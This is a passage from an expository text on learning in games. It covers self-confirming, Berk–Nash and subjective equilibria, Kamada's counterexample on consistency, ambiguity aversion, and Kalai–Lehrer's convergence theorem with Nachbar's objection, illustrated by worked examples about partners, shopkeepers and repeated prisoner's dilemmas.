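Levine and Fudenberg generalised this idea in their 1993 paper with a property called observed deviators, sometimes called identified deviators. Suppose a player's deviation brings the game to an information set it would not otherwise have reached. In a game with observed deviators, the other players could not have brought the game there by deviating while this player kept to their strategy. Two-player games have this property if neither player forgets what they knew or did. So do games in which every information set is a single node, and games played in stages where everyone sees all earlier actions. The original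 partners' game lacks it because either partner can bring the arbitrator in.

In a game with observed deviators and known odds, every unitary self-confirming equilibrium with independent beliefs has a Nash outcome. One can see why by building the Nash equilibrium:

1. Leave everything on the path of play as it is.
2. Find each information set off the path to which a single player's deviation could lead, and replace the plan there with what that player believes would happen.
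3. Check that no information set needs two different replacements. None does, because only one player's deviation can lead there.

Each player's opponents would now do exactly what that player expects, so each strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies, and the path of play is unchanged. The argument requires independent beliefs because the replacement plans must be ordinary strategies that the opponents could follow separately, and unitary beliefs because a role with two beliefs would require two replacements at the same point in the game.

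Fudenberg and Levine describe a 2004 study by Pradeep Dubey and Ori Haimanko of players who repeatedly face a game in which everyone sees all earlier moves. The players choose best responses to beliefs that fit their data, and play settles at a unitary self-confirming equilibrium with independent beliefs. Its outcome is therefore a Nash outcome, even if some of the players' beliefs are false. The outcome need not be sensible, since L in the L/R game also qualifies.

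### Kamada's counterexample and strong consistency

Levine and Fudenberg also looked for a condition on beliefs, which they called consistency, that would guarantee a Nash outcome in games without observed deviators. Let H(sᵢ) be the information sets that play could reach when player i uses sᵢ, whatever the others do. A self-confirming equilibrium is consistent if, for every sᵢ that i uses, i's belief is correct at every information set in H(sᵢ), including those off the path. One justification is that people occasionally slip or experiment. If partner 2 sometimes called by accident, partner 1 would see how the arbitrator decides.

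Consistency rules out the partners' original disagreement. The arbitrator's information set is in H(sᵢ) for both partners, since each could stay while the other calls. Both must therefore be right about λ, so they can't both stay. In their Theorem 4, Levine and Fudenberg claimed that consistency, together with unitary and independent beliefs, always leads to a Nash outcome, and they derived the result for games with observed deviators from it. According to the slides, the additional beliefs that consistency requires to be correct in these games don't affect the player's own decision.

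Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved Theorem 4 with a counterexample. A variation on the partners' game shows how the theorem can fail. It is not Kamada's own example, but it is easier to follow here than a new game.

Suppose that when partner 1 calls, partner 2 can settle or fight. If she settles, he gets 2 and she gets 1. If she fights, the case goes to the arbitrator. The case also goes to the arbitrator if partner 1 stays and partner 2 calls. The arbitrator knows only that there is a dispute, not how it arose, and would in fact choose R, which gives everything to partner 2.

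| | What is true | Partner 1 believes | Partner 2 believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator's choice | R | R | L |
| Partner 2's response to a call | settle | fight | settle |

Partner 2 thinks the arbitrator would award her nothing, so she stays, and she plans to settle if partner 1 calls. Partner 1 is right about the arbitrator but wrongly expects partner 2 to fight, so he expects 0 from calling and stays. Both earn 1 and see nothing unexpected.

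This equilibrium is consistent. If partner 1 stays, the game can still reach the arbitrator through a call by partner 2, so consistency requires partner 1's belief about the arbitrator to be correct, and it is. He is wrong about how partner 2 would respond if he called, but that cannot come up while he stays. Partner 2 stays and would settle if partner 1 called, so no case reaches the arbitrator whatever partner 1 does. Consistency therefore does not restrict her belief about the arbitrator.

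Yet no Nash equilibrium has both partners staying. Partner 2 stays only if λ is at least 2/3. Partner 1 would then get 2 from calling if she settled and 3λ ≥ 2 if she fought, so he would call rather than stay for 1.

The trouble is that consistency depends on a part of partner 2's plan that she never carries out. Because she plans to settle, her strategy keeps play from reaching the arbitrator, and she need not be right about the award. If she planned to fight instead, the path of play would be the same, but her strategy would allow play to reach the arbitrator, and she would have to be right.

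Kamada repaired the theorem by replacing consistency with a more restrictive condition, strong consistency. With unitary and independent beliefs, every strongly consistent self-confirming equilibrium has a Nash outcome. Any condition that achieves this must exclude the partners' arrangement, which consistency allows. It could require partner 2 to be right about the arbitrator, in which case she would call and expect 3, or partner 1 to be right about her willingness to settle, in which case he would call and expect 2.

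The result for games with observed deviators still holds after the correction. Kamada showed that self-confirming equilibria in those games are already strongly consistent, so the corrected theorem covers them. Fudenberg and Levine accepted in their survey that their original definition of consistency was too weak.

Strong consistency guarantees a Nash outcome, but a self-confirming equilibrium can have a Nash outcome without being strongly consistent. Suppose that in the partners' game without settlements, R now gives both partners 3 and L gives both nothing. The arbitrator would choose R, but both partners expect L and stay. This equilibrium is not consistent, because a call by either partner would show the other that the belief was false, so it is not strongly consistent either. Staying is still a Nash outcome, since the arbitrator could plan L, which would make both partners' beliefs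 correct.

Shimoji (2012), in *Outcome-equivalence of self-confirming equilibrium and Nash equilibrium*, found a weaker condition that allows for such cases. It requires certain players to share beliefs about certain information sets, but those beliefs can be wrong off the path. When beliefs are unitary and independent, a self-confirming equilibrium has a Nash outcome exactly when it meets this condition. The two partners who both wrongly expect L meet it, but the partners who each expect the arbitrator to favour the other do not.

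## What players observe, and what happens when their models are wrong

In the games so far, everyone saw every move in the rounds they played. People often see much less. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction may learn only the winning price, and a shopkeeper may know his own takings but not his rival's prices. Players with so little information can keep false beliefs even about things that happen in every round.

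### Feedback functions

Suppose the rival in the L/R game trades in her own town whether or not the shopkeeper opens a branch there. Each day she either charges normal prices (u) or cuts them (d), and normal prices always earn her more. The shopkeeper gets 2 if he stays out. If he opens a branch, he gets 3 when she charges normal prices and 0 when she cuts them. In the only Nash equilibrium, she therefore charges normal prices every day and he opens the branch.

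If he can see the prices in her window, he knows that she never cuts them, and staying out cannot be part of a self-confirming equilibrium. If he sees only his own takings, he gets 2 a day from staying out whatever she charges. He never observes her decision, although it is on the path of play, so he can go on believing that she cuts her prices a third of the time or more.

Game theorists describe what player i sees with a feedback function fᵢ. When i chooses aᵢ and the others choose a₋ᵢ, player i receives the message fᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). The message could be the whole course of play, everyone's results or, as with the shopkeeper's takings, only i's own result. Let ν be the true distribution of the others' actions and μ the distribution that player i believes in. The feedback confirms μ if, for every message m,

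μ({a₋ᵢ : fᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = m}) = ν({a₋ᵢ : fᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = m}).

In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player best responds to a belief that the feedback confirms, meaning that the player receives each message exactly as often as expected.

A feedback function groups together the actions of others that the player cannot tell apart. Coarser feedback merges some of these groups. A belief that gives each smaller group its true probability also gives each merged group its true probability, so every belief consistent with the finer feedback is consistent with the coarser feedback. A belief consistent with the coarser feedback may be inconsistent with the finer feedback. Only the true belief is consistent with feedback that always identifies the others' actions, while every belief is consistent with feedback that always gives the same message.

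The shopkeeper can tell u from d by his takings if he opens a branch, but not if he stays out. If he can see the window, he learns her prices either way. Formenti notes that self-confirming and Nash equilibria coincide when players can work out their own payoffs from the feedback and their own actions do not affect what they learn about others.

### Private information and the odds of chance events

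Players may also have private information, such as their hand of cards or their costs. Game theorists model this by letting Nature draw a type for each player, which only that player sees. A strategy then gives an action for each type, and a player's prior is their probability distribution over Nature's draws.

In *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine suppose that Nature draws new types each round from a fixed distribution. A player who sees only the others' actions could be wrong about how common each type is, what each type does, or both. Seeing Nature's draws too removes both errors, so the self-confirming equilibria are then the same as the Nash equilibria with a common and correct prior. If nobody's payoff depends on anyone else's type, seeing the actions alone is enough for self-confirming and Nash equilibria to have the same strategies. If players see nothing,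 every combination of undominated strategies is a self-confirming equilibrium.

One of their examples fits this story. A market rises with probability 2/3 and otherwise falls, and an adviser knows in advance which it will do. She earns more by being right, so she recommends buying before a rise and selling before a fall. Her client gives his broker a standing instruction either to follow the advice or to do the opposite. The client gains 1 if the trade is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. He sees the advice each time, but not the market or his returns, perhaps because he won't open the account until he retires.

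The client knows the true odds of a rise. But he believes that the adviser always says "buy" before a fall and tosses a coin before a rise. He therefore expects to hear "buy" with probability

1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3,

which is exactly how often he hears it. On his theory the advice is right only a third of the time, so he tells the broker to do the opposite and expects to gain 1/3 per round. In fact he loses 1 every round. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, although in the only Nash equilibrium with the correct prior he follows the advice. A single look at his account would show him a loss where he expected a gain, and regular looks would destroy his theory.

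A second example is meant as a criticism of economists who apply Nash equilibrium to people with different priors. A minister is equally likely to favour either of two policies and always adopts the one she favours. Two investors can each take a safe 3/4 or bet on a policy, which pays 1 if she adopts it and 0 if not. One investor thinks she favours the left policy with probability 0.9, and the other thinks the same of the right policy. In the Nash equilibrium with these priors, both investors know how the minister behaves, so each bets on the policy they think she favours and expects 0.9. But anyone who watched her decisions would find that she adopts each policy half the time, so both investors would learn to take the safe 3/4. If they saw nothing, the two bets would be self-confirming, but so would any other choices. Feedback that teaches people how others behave usually also teaches them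 the odds.

The 2001 draft of *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* mentions jurors who all want to convict the guilty and free the innocent. Experienced jurors may learn how other jurors vote, but they never find out whether a defendant was guilty. They can therefore agree about one another's behaviour but disagree indefinitely about what a piece of evidence proves.

### Reasoning from what others can see

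A player who knows what others observe can sometimes draw conclusions about events they have not seen themselves. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015), in *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium*, study players who each see only part of the result but know one another's payoffs and what the others see. Each player has a partition of the game tree's end points, which groups together those the player cannot tell apart.

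Their opening example has a backer who can support player 2 in a game of matching pennies against player 3. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1. The backer gets player 2's result plus 0.1, and gets 0 by staying out. If the backer thinks player 2 wins with probability w, support is worth

1.1w − 0.9(1 − w) = 2w − 0.9,

so the backer stays out when w is below 0.45.

Suppose the match takes place only if the backer supports it. If the backer never does, players 2 and 3 have no chance to learn how to play against each other, and the backer may reasonably fear that player 2 would usually lose. Now suppose players 2 and 3 play every day whether or not the backer supports them, and see each other's choices. A backer who stays out still sees only their own payoff of 0, but knows that players 2 and 3 have had plenty of practice. By now they should have learned to play the Nash equilibrium of matching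 pennies, where each wins half the time. Supporting the match then has an expected payoff of 0.1, so the backer should support it.

The conclusion depends on the backer being confident that the other two have settled into a stable pattern. If player 3 were still exploiting a beginner's habits, staying out could be right. Fudenberg and Kamada also allow correlated beliefs, like those about the two sisters, because an outsider may know that two people have learned to coordinate without knowing which choice they settled on.

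### Aversion to unknown odds

A player's observations are often consistent with a range of probabilities. In the original L/R game, a shopkeeper who stays out (L) never learns what share of rivals would start a price war. Suppose he thinks the share could be anything from 0 to 0.6, with an average estimate of 0.3. The expected payoff from R is then 3 · 0.7 = 2.1, so a player who maximises expected payoff chooses R over L, which pays 2. A player who judges each action by its worst case assumes a share of 0.6, values R at 3 · 0.4 = 1.2 and stays at L.

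Economists use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty about the odds. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, which Formenti retells, uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In each case they prefer the bet whose odds they know, but no single estimate of the number of black balls justifies both choices.

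Between averaging and the worst case lies a range of attitudes. Battigalli and colleagues use a criterion that values a strategy s at

φ⁻¹( ∫ φ(U(s, σ)) μ(dσ) ),

where U(s, σ) is the expected payoff if the others' true distribution of play is σ, and μ is the player's belief about σ. The more sharply the function φ curves, the more the player dislikes variation in U. Suppose the shopkeeper thinks shares of 0 and 0.6 are equally likely, so that R is worth either 3 or 1.2. With φ(x) = −e^(−αx), he values R at about 2.06 if α is 0.1, and tries it. If α is 1 he values it at about 1.74 and stays out. As α grows, the value falls towards the worst case of 1.2.

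L was already a self-confirming outcome for anyone whose estimate was 1/3 or higher, so in this game ambiguity aversion only gives more people a reason to choose L. In other games, ambiguity aversion produces new outcomes. In an example from Battigalli and colleagues, player 1 can take a sure payoff, say 1.4, or play one of two versions of matching pennies. The low-stakes version pays 2 for a win and 1 for a loss, and the high-stakes version pays 4 or 0.

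An expected-payoff player ends up at high stakes. Whatever he believes, at least one of heads and tails is worth 2 or more there, so he never takes the 1.4. If he kept playing for low stakes, he would learn that both sides come up equally often and that the low-stakes game is worth only 1.5. High stakes is also the only Nash outcome.

A very ambiguity-averse player who has always played for low stakes knows that this choice is worth 1.5, but he has no experience of how people play for high stakes, where either side could bring him 0 every time. He therefore keeps playing for low stakes. Someone who has always taken the 1.4 has seen neither game and can fear getting 1 from low stakes and 0 from high stakes, so he keeps taking the 1.4. Battigalli and colleagues prove that, when players observe their own payoffs, the set of self-confirming equilibria can only grow as ambiguity aversion increases.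 Players learn the odds of their usual choice from experience but not those of the alternatives, so greater aversion makes only the alternatives less attractive.

The example assumes that the player does not choose by tossing a coin. A fair coin would guarantee him an average of 2 in the high-stakes game however his opponents played, so ambiguity would no longer be a reason to avoid that game.

### When every available model is wrong

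Ambiguity-averse players may not know the odds, but they assume the truth is among the possibilities they consider. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) drop this assumption. Each player has a set of models that may not include the true one. The equilibrium is named after John Nash and the statistician Robert Berk, who in 1966 studied what people come to believe when they learn using a wrong model.

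Let Q(y | x) be the true probability of result y after action x, Q_θ(y | x) the probability according to model θ, and σ(x) the frequency with which the player takes x. Esponda and Pouzo measure how badly model θ fits by

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) Σ_y Q(y | x) ln [Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)].

This is a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the model is right about every action the player uses, and positive otherwise. Actions the player never takes have no weight.

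The measure follows from Bayes' rule. After t rounds, the evidence has multiplied the odds of model 1 against model 2 by a factor of roughly

exp(t · [K(σ, θ₂) − K(σ, θ₁)]).

If model 1's log-likelihood is higher than a rival's by an average of 0.1 per round, its odds against that rival grow about 22,000-fold over a hundred rounds. The learner ends up certain of the best-fitting model, even if it is false. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given their belief, and that belief puts all its weight on the best-fitting models, those with the smallest K.

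Esponda and Pouzo's main example is a monopolist who has no costs and can charge 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The monopolist thinks average sales are a − b · price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line through the true sales figures has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside the ranges he considers possible.

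1. If he always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. This predicts sales at 2 correctly, but it also predicts 10 sales at the high price and a revenue of 100. He raises the price.
2. If he always charges 10, the best fits correctly predict 2 sales there and at least 26 at the low price, for a revenue above 50. He cuts the price.
3. If he charges 2 in 35 rounds out of 36 and 10 in the other, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 10/3. It predicts a revenue of 66⅔ at either price, so he is willing to mix them in this way.

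Only the mixture is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. It earns the monopolist 1⅓ less per round than always charging 2. He keeps getting data on both prices, but his forecasts of 33⅓ sales at the low price and 6⅔ at the high one are both wrong. His average revenue doesn't reveal these errors, because it is 66⅔, exactly as he expects. With a at its upper limit, the best-fitting b makes forecast and actual revenue equal on average.

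False beliefs survive in a self-confirming equilibrium because the player lacks evidence, but here they survive because the player's model cannot fit the evidence. Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance. A student's second performance is independent of the first, so weak performers tend to improve and strong ones tend to get worse. The instructor does not know about this regression to the mean and concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. In equilibrium the instructor criticises even some above-average work, even though this harms the instructor's reputation.

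If the players' models include the truth, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. If the data also single out one prediction for every action, including untried ones, it is a Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if such learners' behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but they do not prove that it always settles. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) applies the concept to problems in which present choices affect future conditions.

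### Players who distrust their own models

The monopolist never wonders why he sells 2 units at the high price when he expected nearly 7. Formenti's 2026 thesis is about players who suspect that their models are wrong. Such a player has one or more conjectures about the others that the feedback confirms, but regards them as approximations. To value action a under a conjecture q, the player considers every other distribution p, adds a penalty c(p, q) for its distance from q, and takes the lowest total:

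min over p of [U(a, p) + c(p, q)].

A smaller penalty means a greater fear of being wrong.

Better feedback can remove equilibria but not add any. If feedback f lets players infer everything that feedback g does, every equilibrium under f is also an equilibrium under g.

However, more aversion to uncertainty can also remove equilibria. In Formenti's counterexample, both players see all actions. In a relabeled version, player 1 chooses a risky or a safe project, and player 2 decides whether to join the risky one.

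| | Player 2 joins | Player 2 stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Risky project | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Safe project | ½, 0 | ½, 1 |

Suppose player 1 always takes the risky project and player 2 always joins. The only conjecture player 1's observations confirm is that she joins with certainty. Let x be the probability of joining that he fears might be true, with a penalty of k(1 − x)². The risky project is then worth the minimum over x of x + k(1 − x)². With k = 1, the minimum is ¾, at x = ½, and he prefers the risky project to the safe project's payoff of ½. With k = 0.4, the minimum is 0.4, at x = 0, so he switches to the safe project and the original play is no longer an equilibrium.

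Even a Nash equilibrium can fail in this way without any change in aversion. If both players choose each action half the time, both projects have an expected payoff of ½. But with k = 1, the fearful player 1 values the risky project at only ¼ and would always choose the safe one.

In the work of Battigalli and colleagues, experience leaves players with no doubt about the results of their habitual choice. Formenti's player 1 still worries that his partner won't join, although he has seen her join every time. This worry is hard to justify if nothing ever changes, but easier to justify if he suspects that the past is a poor guide to the future. Formenti shows that the earlier result, that more aversion never removes an equilibrium, still holds if players observe their own payoffs and fear only alternatives that their feedback could not distinguish from their conjecture.

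### Discovering new options

All these players at least know which actions are possible. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, shows that without this knowledge there may be no self-confirming equilibrium. In his example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two actions the agent could take, and delegating is better for her in either case. The agent also has a third action she has never thought of, which is best for him and gives her a payoff of 0.

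The manager delegates, the agent takes the third option, and the manager discovers that it exists. From then on she does the job herself. Delegating was rational given her view of the game, but it changed that view, so the original game has no stable state. Her discovery differs from ordinary learning because it adds a possibility instead of ruling some out.

Schipper models a sequence of games in which players update what they are aware of after each round. He proves that for every finite game with unawareness, some such sequence, with rational play at each step, leads to a game in which rational play reveals nothing new. That final game has a self-confirming equilibrium. Players may still see it differently, and each may remain unaware of actions that another player knows about.

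## Subjective equilibrium in a repeated game

Most of the players discussed so far either met a stranger in each round or cared only about the current round. When the same players meet repeatedly and care about the future, each needs a view of how the others would respond to anything that might happen, and most of those responses never occur. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer defined an equilibrium for this setting in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1991), published in *Econometrica* in 1993.

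### Beliefs about a whole relationship

Let f = (f₁, …, fₙ) be the strategies that the players actually use in an infinitely repeated game. Player i's belief is another list, fⁱ = (f₁ⁱ, …, fₙⁱ), in which fⱼⁱ is the strategy i expects from j. This notation also covers a player who is unsure which strategy a partner is using, because by Kuhn's theorem any probability distribution over strategies is equivalent to a single strategy that gives each course of play the same probability as the distribution does. For example, believing that a partner is a grim trigger with probability q and otherwise a soft touch is equivalent to expecting a partner who cooperates until the player's first defection, then tosses a weighted coin once and either defects forever, with probability q, or keeps cooperating.

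Let μ_f be the probability distribution over infinite courses of play that the strategies f produce. Then f is a subjective equilibrium if every player i has a belief fⁱ such that

1. fᵢⁱ = fᵢ, so i knows their own strategy,
2. fᵢ is a best response to the strategies i expects from the others, counting all future rounds, and
3. μ_{fⁱ} = μ_f, so i attaches the true probability to every course of play.

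Because of the third condition, a player who keeps records and updates by Bayes' rule will only grow more confident in their beliefs. The condition is much the same as in a unitary self-confirming equilibrium, but it applies to the game tree of the whole repeated game.

The second condition is more demanding than for players who cared only about the current round, because a patient player may accept a lower payoff now to learn something she can use later. The threshold q ≥ 1/(2δ) from the prisoner's dilemma already allows for this. A player who defects finds out at once whether her partner will cooperate no matter what she does, and if so she can exploit him in every later round. She cooperates only if the chance of that discovery doesn't justify the risk. In a subjective equilibrium, players can be badly wrong about each other, but none of them expects to gain overall from an experiment.

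### Cooperators and defectors who are never contradicted

Ann and Bob repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one defects. Both follow the strategy "always cooperate, whatever happens", but each believes the other is playing a grim trigger. As before, cooperation is a best response to a grim trigger when δ ≥ 1/2. In that case, their strategies and beliefs form a subjective equilibrium, because both also expect to see cooperation in every round, and they do.

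These strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because Bob would cooperate whatever Ann did. She could defect in every round and get 5 each time instead of 3, for a discounted total of 50 instead of 30 when δ = 0.9. However, if both played grim trigger, as each believes the other does, they would still cooperate in every round and their strategies would form a Nash equilibrium, so lasting cooperation is a Nash equilibrium outcome.

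Now suppose that each expects the other to defect in every round. Defecting is then a best response whatever the discount factor, and again neither sees anything unexpected. Their actual strategies could be friendlier, though. Each might defect only until the other cooperates once, then play grim trigger. If Ann cooperated in every round, she would get 0 in the first and 3 in each later one, for a discounted total of 27 when δ = 0.9, compared with 10 from permanent defection. But she thinks cooperating would lower her payoff by 1 and not change Bob's play, so she never tries it, and neither does Bob.

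### Why the play is Nash play

Kalai and Lehrer proved that if monitoring is perfect and players know their own payoffs, play in a subjective equilibrium approximates play in a Nash equilibrium. If beliefs match the course of play exactly, the proof is the replacement argument from the discussion of observed deviators. It works here because everyone sees who deviated first, so no two replacements conflict.

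Their theorem also covers beliefs that are only nearly right, which matters for learning because a learner's forecasts rarely become perfect. In a subjective η-equilibrium, each player's probabilities for future events are within η of the true ones. For every ε > 0 there is an η > 0 such that every subjective η-equilibrium has almost the same play as some ε-Nash equilibrium, with no event's probability differing by more than ε. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy.

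One can prove this by contradiction. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) does so for a closely related version. Take a game with finitely many rounds and suppose the claim fails. Then there is a sequence of strategy lists whose errors in belief shrink to zero, although none of them comes close to Nash play. A subsequence converges to a limit where the errors are zero, so play in the limit is exactly Nash play. Lists far enough along the subsequence must then be close to Nash play, which is a contradiction. The result extends to infinite games with discounting because rounds in the distant future hardly affect anyone's payoff.

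The theorem does not determine which Nash equilibrium the players reach. When players are patient, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has many Nash equilibria, including endless cooperation and endless defection. Without perfect monitoring, players who observe different things can settle on play that no Nash equilibrium produces.

### Grain of truth and the merging of opinions

In a subjective equilibrium, people's forecasts are already correct. In a companion paper, *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Kalai and Lehrer asked how people with different initial beliefs might reach one. Their main assumption is that each player's initial belief contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. The proof needs only a slightly weaker condition, absolute continuity, which means that a player never gives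 zero probability to an event that has a positive chance of happening.

A family of strategies from their work shows how this helps. Let c_t be the strategy that cooperates for t rounds, or until the other player defects if that comes first, and then defects forever. The grim trigger is c_∞. Suppose Ann and Bob each put probability 1/2 on the other being a grim trigger, 1/4 on c₁, 1/8 on c₂ and so on, and let δ be 0.9.

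In each round Ann can defect now or wait at least one more round. Let a be the probability that Bob cooperates in this round, and b the probability that he also cooperates in the next one if she does not defect first. Waiting costs her 2 if Bob cooperates now and 1 if he doesn't. It gains her 4 in the next round, discounted by δ, if he is still cooperating then. She should therefore wait if

4δb > 2a + (1 − a) = 1 + a.

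In the first round a = 1 and b = 3/4, so the left side is 2.7 and the right side is 2. The condition holds in every later round too, so Ann's best response is the grim trigger. Bob reasons the same way. Each initially gives the other's real strategy a probability of 1/2, and that probability rises as they cooperate.

| Rounds of cooperation seen | Probability that cooperation lasts forever |
|---|---|
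| 1 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.941 |
| 10 | 0.998 |

More pessimistic beliefs would have made one player defect at some point, after which both would defect forever. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that optimal players with beliefs over this family always end in one of these two ways, and that both outcomes are Nash play.

The general result behind the table is a theorem that the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Let μ be the true distribution over courses of play and μ̃ a learner's belief. If μ is absolutely continuous with respect to μ̃, then with true probability 1

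sup_A |μ(A | hₜ) − μ̃(A | hₜ)| → 0 as t grows.

Here hₜ is the history up to round t, and A ranges over all events, including ones that depend on the infinite future. We say that the learner's opinion merges with the truth.

Suppose Bob's strategy involves no randomising and Ann gives it an initial probability of 1/1000. The probability she assigns to his actual sequence of choices can then never fall below 1/1000. This probability is the product of the probabilities she gave to his actual choice in each round. Each time she gives that choice a probability of 1/2 or less, the product at least halves, and ten halvings would bring it to 1/1024. This can therefore happen at most nine times, even in an infinite game. If Bob does randomise, Ann learns the probabilities of his choices but cannot learn to predict the random outcomes. If her initial weight on his strategy is λ, her expected total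 forecasting error over all rounds, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most ln(1/λ), or about 6.9 for λ = 1/1000. This bound is finite for any positive λ, so a smaller grain of truth delays learning but does not prevent it.

Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem puts these pieces together:

1. Each player starts with a best response to their beliefs. After any history they thought possible, the rest of that strategy is still a best response to their updated beliefs.
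2. By merging, each player's forecasts eventually come within η of the truth. From then on the players are in a subjective η-equilibrium of the remaining game.
3. By the equivalence theorem, play from that point on is almost the same as in an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The players don't need to know one another's payoffs or learn one another's full strategies. Ann can be wrong about how Bob would punish a defection, as long as she is right about what he does while she cooperates.

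### Nachbar's objection

The theorem assumes that players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. A player cannot guarantee this by allowing for every possible strategy, because for any forecasting method there is an opponent who defeats it. In each round, this opponent goes left if the method gives "left" a probability of 1/2 or less, and right otherwise, so the forecast is always wrong by at least 1/2. Players can therefore learn to predict only some of the possible strategies, and for the theorem to apply, these must include their opponents' best responses.

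*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) uses matching pennies to show how this can fail. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ. Suppose each player thinks the other either tosses a fair coin in every round, always plays heads, or always plays tails. The following initial beliefs are illustrative.

| | Fair coin | Always heads | Always tails |
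|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's belief about player 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Player 2's belief about player 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Player 1 expects heads with probability 0.55, so he plays heads. Player 2 expects heads with probability 0.45, so she also plays heads, hoping for a mismatch. Player 1 wins the first round. Each now thinks the other will probably play heads again, so in the second round he plays heads, she plays tails, and she wins.

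Player 1 has seen one head and one tail. Of the three strategies he considered possible, only the fair coin fits these observations. Against a fair coin every choice has an expected payoff of 0, so he has no reason to stop playing heads. Player 2 has seen only heads and becomes more and more certain that he will continue, so she plays tails forever. Player 1 loses every round from the second onwards and keeps believing he faces a fair coin. Even after twenty tails in a row, which a fair coin would produce about once in a million tries, he has no other explanation.

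Both players optimise throughout and update by Bayes' rule, but their play does not resemble the only Nash equilibrium, in which both randomise equally in every round. This is because each player's best response is to react to what they see, but neither player's belief allows for an opponent who does so. Tossing a fair coin is a best response only for a player who thinks the opponent is exactly as likely to play heads as tails in every round. Given the three possibilities each player considers, that requires certainty that the opponent is tossing a fair coin, so both players would toss coins only if they started in equilibrium.

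Adding more strategies to the list does not help. Nachbar considers sets of strategies that are neutral, in the sense that they are not tailored to the game's equilibria. If such a set contains a strategy for one player, it contains the corresponding strategy for the other, and also the variants one gets by swapping its actions. The strategies that depend on at most the last ten rounds form a neutral set, and so do those that a finite computer program can carry out. He proves that in matching pennies, rock–paper–scissors and the battle of the sexes, no beliefs over a neutral set can satisfy both of the following requirements:

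- each player learns to predict the other whenever both use strategies in the set, and
- each player has a best response in the set.

If players are impatient enough, the same holds for every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, one at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does.

The proof uses what Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, calls an evil twin. For any deterministic strategy for player 1 in matching pennies, player 2 has a strategy, the evil twin, that beats it in every round. The evil twin is no more complicated, since it works out what player 1's strategy would do and then plays the other side, so a neutral set that includes player 1's strategy must also include its evil twin. If player 1 can learn to predict the evil twin, he would at some point foresee an endless series of losses and change course, which means his strategy was not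 optimal. If he cannot learn to predict it, the first requirement fails. The argument also applies to randomised strategies, because a randomised strategy can be a best response only if the deterministic strategies it mixes are best responses too.

The 2003 paper extends the result to players who randomise and only approximately optimise, so modest limits on rationality do not remove the conflict. According to the abstract of the earlier paper's published version (Nachbar, 1997), in many games with neutral beliefs, each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played.

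The prisoner's dilemma avoids the problem in two ways. For impatient players, permanent defection is simple and is always a best response. For patient players, the family c_t contains its own best responses, but it is not neutral, since it includes "cooperate for ten rounds, then defect" and leaves out "defect for ten rounds, then cooperate". Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is enough to make the best response fall outside the family. Ann and Bob learned to cooperate partly because they already shared beliefs about what kind of opponent was possible.

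Nachbar concludes only that caution and optimisation are not enough to guarantee that learning succeeds. He also accepts that failing to predict an opponent is not always a serious problem. Suppose each player in matching pennies believes that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability and estimates it from past rounds. Both are wrong, since both are adjusting their play. Yet heads and tails each still come up half the time in the long run, and each player comes to expect heads half the time, as in equilibrium. In other games, players who learn this way can fall into cycles that an outside observer would easily notice but that they never detect.

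Uncertainty about payoffs can cause a similar breakdown. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) describes very simple games of incomplete information in which players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

### Weaker conditions on beliefs

One response is that Kalai and Lehrer assumed more than they needed. Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, gives an example in which two people repeatedly choose between two meeting places. Meeting at the first is worth 2 to each, meeting at the second is worth 1, and failing to meet is worth 0. A player prefers the first place if the other will be there with probability greater than 1/3.

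Suppose each thinks that the other goes to the first place with a fixed probability θ, and considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of finding the other there in round t, after meeting there in every earlier round, is then t/(t + 1). It starts at 1/2, so both go to the first place, and it rises with every meeting, so they keep going there. But the initial belief gives the actual course of play through round t a probability of

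1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1),

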